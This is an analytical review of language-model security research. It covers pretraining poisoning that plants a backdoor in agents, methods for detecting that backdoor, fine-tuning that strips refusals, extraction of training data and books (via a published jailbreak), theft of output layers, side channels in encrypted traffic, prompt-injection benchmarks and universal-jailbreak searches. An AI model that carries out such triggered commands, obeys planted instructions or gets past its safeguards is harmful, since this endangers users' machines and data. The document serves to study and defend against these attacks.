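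Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that act as agents and type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, followed by three stages of clean training. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt. This rule is generous to the attacker, but reasonable for an agent that meets the same trigger many times.

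Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, which leaves little doubt that the poisoning and the trigger together caused the behavior. A second trigger, a rare string of characters planted in material the agent reads, was much less effective, with a success rate that reached 10.5% in the largest model.

The two studies planted different kinds of behaviour, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A general preference for one company can come up in any conversation, including those that instruction training covers, but a triggered command comes up only with its trigger, which clean training data is unlikely to contain, so that training doesn't correct it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that later training teaches the agent how to use its tools without correcting its false belief about what the trigger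 calls for. Their poison was also most effective when it read as ordinary prose, which is harder to filter out than text with an unusual format.

But their attack needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare-string trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, while Souly and colleagues got reliable gibberish from roughly the same amount of poisoned text. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger at such low rates, so it is too early to say how many documents a dangerous backdoor requires. The evidence so far suggests 250 would not be enough for one that has to survive a full training process and work reliably. The rise in success with model size is still worrying, since the largest model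 in the study was far smaller than frontier models.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor in those agents. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Testers have no realistic chance of finding the trigger by trying inputs unless they have some idea of what it is, so several researchers have looked for traces of it inside the model.

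Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the rule first and tested it on backdoors built afterwards. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then tested eight models trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the method. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but not overall. This result is much weaker in practice because the person searching doesn't know which place to look at.

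Other methods narrow the search for a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent in a model with 7 billion weights. The method ranked phrases related to the trigger's meaning highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn that the topic deserves attention but would still have no demonstration of the bad behaviour.

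These detectors look for backdoors that a model learned from examples, so they do not contradict the proof that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient test finds. They also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. Another defence is to monitor what an agent does. The agent in *SilentCall* gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it also makes a hidden tool call that sends data out. Someone reading only the answers would not notice the attack, but software that checks each tool call might catch it. Hu and colleagues also consider such checks the more practical defence, because no one can guarantee clean data and the attack has to end in some action.

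### How further training removes refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards without poisoned data by training it until it stops refusing. This takes little training because refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023) described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and found that a little further training can revive them.

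Researchers report undoing models' safety training with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model of its day, for less than $200 of computing, and that another team did something similar with about a hundred examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ten harmful examples was enough. Harmful requests then succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and between 72% and 79% of the time against a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. A Qwen model twice that size failed in the same way.

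Training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports an experiment that used the same procedure to train the same small Llama model on each of two harmless datasets. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, but only 49.6% after training on a general set of instructions and answers. A company that adapts an open model for its own use therefore has good reason to test the refusals again afterwards.

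Closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. It concludes that restricting open-weight releases misses the real problem, which is fine-tuning itself. The cost was trivial in both cases, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and shut it down, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

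These experiments measure whether a model complies, and most used small or old models. Once the refusals are gone, the danger depends on what the model knows and can do, so a model with little dangerous knowledge poses little threat even if it answers everything.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company finds a flaw in a closed model, it can replace the version that everybody uses. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the old one can keep using it. Anyone who runs the weights can also leave out any filters or monitoring that came with the model.

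Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates they are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute warns that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the estimate is right, an ability that a company keeps behind safeguards today could be available without them in less than a year.

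Open weights can also improve security, because outside researchers can retrain the models, look inside them and repeat one another's results. Much of the work described above would have been impossible without this access, including the experiments on the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and the methods that search for backdoors in the weights. Open models also spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. But the full access that provides these advantages also lets people remove the safeguards.

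Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that resist further training. So far these have held up poorly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred training steps (updates of the weights) or fewer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes the approach as promising but hard to make robust. Other proposals would encrypt parts of a model so that it runs only with permission, but nobody has demonstrated this on a model of frontier size.

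### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusal training fails because the model still has the knowledge, developers could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspect documents, which made up about 8% of the pretraining data. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a small classifier in the last phase of training to put back documents flagged by mistake. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

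To avoid working with dangerous material, the team tested the models' knowledge with public biology questions that stand in for it. Many of these were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option test. The team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no measurable decline.

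The filtered models also resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

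Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle may be getting good data. The biology questions and documents come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to put together. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it, and a better attack might recover the knowledge sooner.

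A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it lacks when someone supplies it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who already has the right passage could often just read it. But when the material is scattered or highly technical, a model that can explain and combine it might still help a lot.

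Filtering also seems to work only for some things. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably less toxic, and are sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, but a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests does not depend on any particular fact. The team also tried teaching models false biology in place of real biology, which added no clear benefit.

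In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a far larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. As in the poisoning studies, Moonshot compared the model with a second version, whose training included that material. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the second version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were available for download by 5 November.

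The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points before any cuts, and removing the material lowered it by less than 10. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve, so removing the obviously relevant text could have only a limited effect. The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably did not affect what K3 had already learned in pretraining.

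Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the cuts achieved that. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, which is higher than the released version of Kimi but lower than the uncut version would have scored. The cuts are much less convincing as a safeguard against misuse, because an attacker could train the released weights on the missing material, and a model that already solves 81% of the tasks would have little left to relearn.

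## Extraction experiments on deployed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights and training data private and sells only its answers. But the answers depend on both, and researchers have recovered long passages of training text by sending queries alone. They recovered a complete layer of weights the same way from each of two older OpenAI models.

### Telling memorised text from a lucky guess

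Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage of training data if its weights hold the passage in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces that passage in its output. A model may have memorised a good deal that nobody manages to extract.

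Any model that writes fluent English will sometimes repeat a phrase from a book by chance, so the length of a match matters. Suppose fluency alone gives a model an even chance of choosing the same next word as a particular book. It would then match five words in a row about 3% of the time, but 37 words in a row less than once in 100 billion tries.

Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) arrived at this figure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by checking news articles written too late to be in the training data. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that length to be safe.

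OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team combined four public datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus and searched it for exact matches with the model's output. This method misses a lot of copied text. When the team checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found copied text in 150 of them, while the corpus search had found it in only 70.

When researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to memorised passages. They then found an unusual kind of input that made the chatbot drop its conversational style and produce text resembling its pretraining data. Memorised text then appeared about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained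 memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

A standard test would have missed most of the memorised text. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chatbot the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly, whereas a related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. The attack no longer works, and it failed on all the other commercial models the team tried. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing.

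### Whole books from four commercial models

When a model memorises books, it raises copyright questions as well as security ones. In two American copyright cases decided in 2025, the judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

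The researchers tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. In the main experiments, they gave the model only a short piece of a book's opening, and if it continued the text correctly, they kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple published jailbreak that submits random variations of a request until one works.

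A copy of a whole book will contain small errors, so the researchers could not require an exact match. Their program finds runs of identical words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs up to ten words apart and discards any under 100 words. The share recovered is the number of matching words in the remaining passages divided by the number of words in the book. The rule is deliberately strict and misses genuine passages that the model outputs in the wrong order.

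The table shows the results of one run with each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs include the requests for more text but not the jailbreak attempts, which were cheap.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |
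| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | $8.16 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984* and of two public domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the team had mainly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. They would presumably have recovered less of an average book. Even a small share can be a lot of text, however. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

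As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening. This is reassuring, but the attempt ended there, so it did not test the matching rule on a long output. A better check came by accident when GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of *A Game of Thrones*, with the book's characters and plot, and the rule counted none of it as extracted.

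Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of companies. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% reflects when the model refused more than how much it had memorised. The clearest difference is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused the first request, while Google's and xAI's did not.

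The team told the four companies about the procedure in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, it still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and the results do not show how their successors behave. The procedure is a poor way to pirate a novel because it cost $120 and produced an imperfect copy. The experiment is more important as evidence that the weights contained the book.

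### A disputed claim about fine-tuned models

In a later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report extracting even more text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reportedly reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

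Cooper, who also co-led the book study, accepts the long passages as evidence but rejects the percentages. The measure counts any run of five words that matches text anywhere in the book, and it draws on 100 outputs for every excerpt, which adds up to about 100 times as much text as the book. If a model has about a 3% chance of producing a given five-word phrase through fluency alone, as in the calculation above, 100 independent attempts will produce it at least once about 96% of the time. The summaries could also reveal wording, because they were about half as long as the excerpts and followed the same order. The researchers removed phrases of five or more words that appeared in the prompt, but shorter hints remained.

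The study's own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues' controls compare the test books with unrelated ones, so they can't show how much of a book's text a detailed summary reveals. Measuring that would require running the procedure on a book the model had never seen.

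Still, chance and leaky summaries probably do not explain everything. GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average before fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. Better imitation of literary prose could explain some of that rise, but not long verbatim passages. In runs of more than 50 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. So fine-tuning can extract much memorised text from some popular books, but the 85–90% figure is not established. The study does not report what the experiments cost, which makes the practical threat harder to judge.

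### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Extracting a long passage shows that the passage was in the training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data without extracting it. The answer can itself reveal private information, for example that someone was a patient at the clinic whose records were used for training. The simplest method measures the probability that the model assigns to the record's text. Training raises the probability of the text it uses, so an unusually high probability suggests that the record was included.

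To test whether a method can identify training data, researchers need some records that were in the training data and some that were not. Developers of closed models do not provide these. Many researchers therefore built test sets after the models were trained, for instance by treating older texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. But newer texts mention different people and events, so a method can score well by distinguishing old texts from new ones, without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

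Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked six of these test sets with a simple classifier that used only which words a text contained, not the language model. They found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same result with other tests that did not use the model. Attacks that query the model should at least outperform such tests, and the paper concluded that current evaluations "cannot be trusted".

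There are also good reasons to expect a weak signal. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that developers train on enormous datasets, often passing over each text only once, so a single record may leave little trace. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Newer methods need only a model's written answers, but the problem with the test sets remains. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that even an updated version of WikiMIA, a popular test set, probably has the same gap in dates between its two groups of texts.

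A fair test would set aside records at random before training, so that they differed from the training records only in whether the model had seen them. A developer could do this easily, but outsiders can do it only with models they train themselves or whose developers have documented such a split. For closed models, the early successes are therefore poor evidence that anyone can identify individual training records. Failing to extract a record also does not show that it was absent from the training data.

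### Recovering one layer of a model

An attacker may want the model itself instead of its training data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered a small part of one by exploiting the last step of the calculation. Before choosing a token, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns:

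scores = W × hidden vector.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. Every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, each list would be a mixture of two fixed lists, and after two different prompts a third would add nothing new. To find h, an attacker can collect the scores for many prompts and count how many of the lists are independent of one another. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the count stopped growing at about 2,048. The attacker can also recover W from the same scores, except for a mixing of its columns that the method cannot undo.

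Commercial services showed only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. They also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which some customers use to control a model's wording. The researchers could work out the score of every token by combining these two features.

With OpenAI's permission, researchers tried the attack on five of its models and found the exact size of each model's hidden vector, which OpenAI confirmed. Finding the size cost $1 for ada (1,024 numbers) and $2 for babbage (2,048), and recovering the whole output layer cost $4 and $12, respectively. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the size cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the team not to publish the sizes. The team did not extract the full output layers of these two versions but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

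An output layer cannot generate text without the rest of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for what they had extracted, and no obvious way to extract deeper layers, whose calculations are not simple mixtures like the output layer's. But they showed that an ordinary customer could recover exact weights from a commercial model.

Before the paper appeared, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that common services now return at most 20 token probabilities. That limit alone would not stop the attack, because the original researchers also found slower versions that needed only one probability or none. All of their versions needed the ability to adjust scores, so restricting that feature matters more.

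### Copying what a model does

Distillation requires no knowledge of a model's internal structure. Someone sends a large number of questions to the model, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model can differ from the original in size, design and weights. It picks up the abilities that the questions exercise but may miss others. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that developers often do this with their own models to transfer what a large model has learned to a cheaper one. Competitors can use the same technique on a model without its developer's permission.

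Distillation is much harder to prevent than the theft of a layer, because a service can withdraw an option for adjusting scores but has to keep providing answers. Each question may also look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as traffic monitoring, since a pattern too weak to notice in one query may become clear over many. Companies look for whole campaigns of distillation because copying can still work when nobody notices the pattern. Distillation produces an imitation, though, and getting the original model requires stealing the weight files.

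### What encrypted traffic reveals

An attacker can obtain some information without querying the model. A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as how long it takes, rather than its intended output. Chat services encrypt their traffic, which hides the words but not how much data is sent. Most services also stream each answer as the model writes it, so an eavesdropper can see the size of each message and the delays between them.

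In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted packets to work out the length of each token, then used a language model to guess the words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) later tried to identify only the topic of a conversation, which is possible even when a service sends several tokens together. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

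The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to each model, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. An attacker using this method would need roughly 20,000 queries to prepare for one topic on one model. The researchers trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers recognised new wordings.

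The researchers scored the classifiers by precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged. A summary score combines the two across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

In this experiment nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering, whereas a real eavesdropper might be looking for one in 10,000. The researchers projected that for 17 models an attacker could still achieve 100% precision while finding 5–20% of the target conversations. The 100% figure is much less certain than it sounds, because it seems to mean only that there were no false alarms in a sample of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. For four models, the projected precision fell to 10.5%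 at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm in a sample of that size would produce. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 1,000, which would give ten false alarms for every real target in the traffic. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own summary, says that the volume and variety of the data limit these projections.

The attack recovers information about the topic, but the experiment does not show that it could reliably pick out rare conversations. Real traffic is also more varied than the test traffic. However, accuracy improved with more training data, and an attacker could watch the same person over several conversations.

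The researchers measured three partial fixes. Adding random text of varying length to each message lowered the attack's score on one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. On another, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. The fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. These reductions may matter more in practice than their size suggests, because even a few extra false alarms can outnumber the correct detections when the topic is rare. Microsoft's Azure service uses the random text, and Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk there.

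OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. McDonald and Bar Or report that other providers declined or did not reply, so the attack may still work against some services. iTnews found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research (*AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*).

Other leaks of this kind remain. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that encrypted traffic still differs measurably between models, and that the type of question affects the timing of the reply. Methods for making models faster can add to these leaks. In speculative decoding, the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model accepts as many as match its own predictions, so the amount of text sent at each step depends on how predictable the answer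 is. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that used this pattern to identify users' queries with more than 90% accuracy.

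## Automated attacks and benchmark tests

The studies described so far each used their own attacks and scoring rules, so nobody can rank models or defences by comparing percentages across studies. Researchers build benchmarks to make such comparisons possible. A benchmark for attacks has a fixed list of things an attacker might want, a set of attacks that try to get them, and a judge that scores each attempt.

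### What a benchmark measures

Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in 2024 to test jailbreaks. It presents a model with harmful requests, and a classifier labels each reply as harmful or not. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published the same year, tests prompt injection. An agent performs ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. Each test pairs one of these tasks with a planted instruction to do something else. Software can check whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, which leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether a written reply is harmful.

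AgentDojo also measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent that did nothing would never obey a planted instruction. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PromptGuard in this way on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The filter cut one attack's success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% under attack with no defence. The filter discards the whole of any document it flags, including the information the agent needs.

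The choice of attacks matters most in testing a defence. Researchers often test a new defence on published attacks. Such a test is static, because the attacks do not adapt to the defence. The designers know these attacks and may have trained the defence on similar ones. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed and try something else.

### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this difference matters by retesting 12 published defences. Most of these had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose and tuned an attack that used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives one result for each type of defence.

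| Type of defence | Example | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | A classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

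AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. PIGuard held up best of the four filters, and the other three failed more than 90% of the time. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run, but this secrecy provided only modest protection. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

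Nasr and colleagues see the same failure in advanced AI systems that researchers had already found in image classifiers. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but an attacker can use others. They add that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark is often one of the easier ones to defeat.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. When attacking filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a product would not normally reveal. The researchers also did not tightly limit computing power. The results show that none of the 12 defences can be relied on against a determined attacker with good information. The defences may still have some use, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

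The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants between them succeeded in all of them. Automated search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. Because a case counted if any participant broke it, the comparison does not show that a typical tester does better than automated search.

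Even a low success rate under an adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works unless it is compared with the rate for the same model undefended. He and colleagues also tested MetaSecAlign on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and their strongest search succeeded on only 12.5% of 40 tasks. But the same search succeeded on only 17.5% when the model had no defence. A small model with 4 billion weights wrote the attacks, and the Llama agent completed only about 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so it may often have failed to carry out the planted ones too. Against GPT-OSS-20B, another undefended open model, the same search succeeded on 92.5% of the tasks.

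### A search for universal jailbreaks

Most of those defences were research prototypes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared the safeguards that companies had put on their leading models by July 2026. FAR.AI published the results as a public ranking and proposed a minimum standard for safeguards.

The team collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are valid. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

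Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

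| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

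On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But both searches tended to do better on the same combinations of domain and model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations that involved a vulnerable model. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The random search found none in biology for any of the four models.

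### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can show

Finding nothing still gives some information. Suppose a share p of all the possible attacks would work against a model. One random attack fails with probability 1 − p, and 1,000 independent attacks all fail with probability

(1 − p)^1000.

If an attack's true success rate were 0.3%, the probability of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A run of 1,000 failures therefore puts the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

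The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with 300,000 working jailbreaks built from these 67 techniques alone, since that is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations. It places no bound on how many attacks of other kinds would work. The 500 expert-chosen attacks can't tighten the 0.3% bound because the expert did not choose them at random.

FAR.AI also states that finding a universal jailbreak for either model would probably cost more than $14,000. This estimate starts from the same bound and turns it into money. It imagines an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is roughly

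price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried for each success,

with a correction for attacks that are nearly the same. When a search finds no successes, the last factor has no finite value. Timm and colleagues then assume about three successes in the whole pool, the most that a result of zero leaves plausible at 95% confidence, and arrive at $14,200.

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on an average cost, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try. It is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, even though the formula depends on each model's prices, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

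The launch statement's comparison of $58 with $14,000 also mixes two calculations. For an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, the median cost of jailbreaking Grok across the five domains was $164, so the gap is about 87-fold rather than 240-fold. The gap is still very large, and the models ranked in the same order when the team varied its assumptions.

### When the judge is wrong

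FAR.AI used a model to score every reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content. To check these scores, members of its red team labelled 600 replies by hand. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

The judge's misses affect this test more than its false alarms do. An attack that never works would need false alarms on 54 of the 72 requests to count as universal, which is practically impossible at a rate of 2.3%. But if the misses were spread evenly across all replies, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record the required 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% and fail the test.

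The judge's misses can't be spread so evenly, because the expert's attacks did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Perhaps the strongest attacks produce more blatant replies, which are easier to recognise. Even so, the judge probably caused FAR.AI to undercount jailbreaks, and the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

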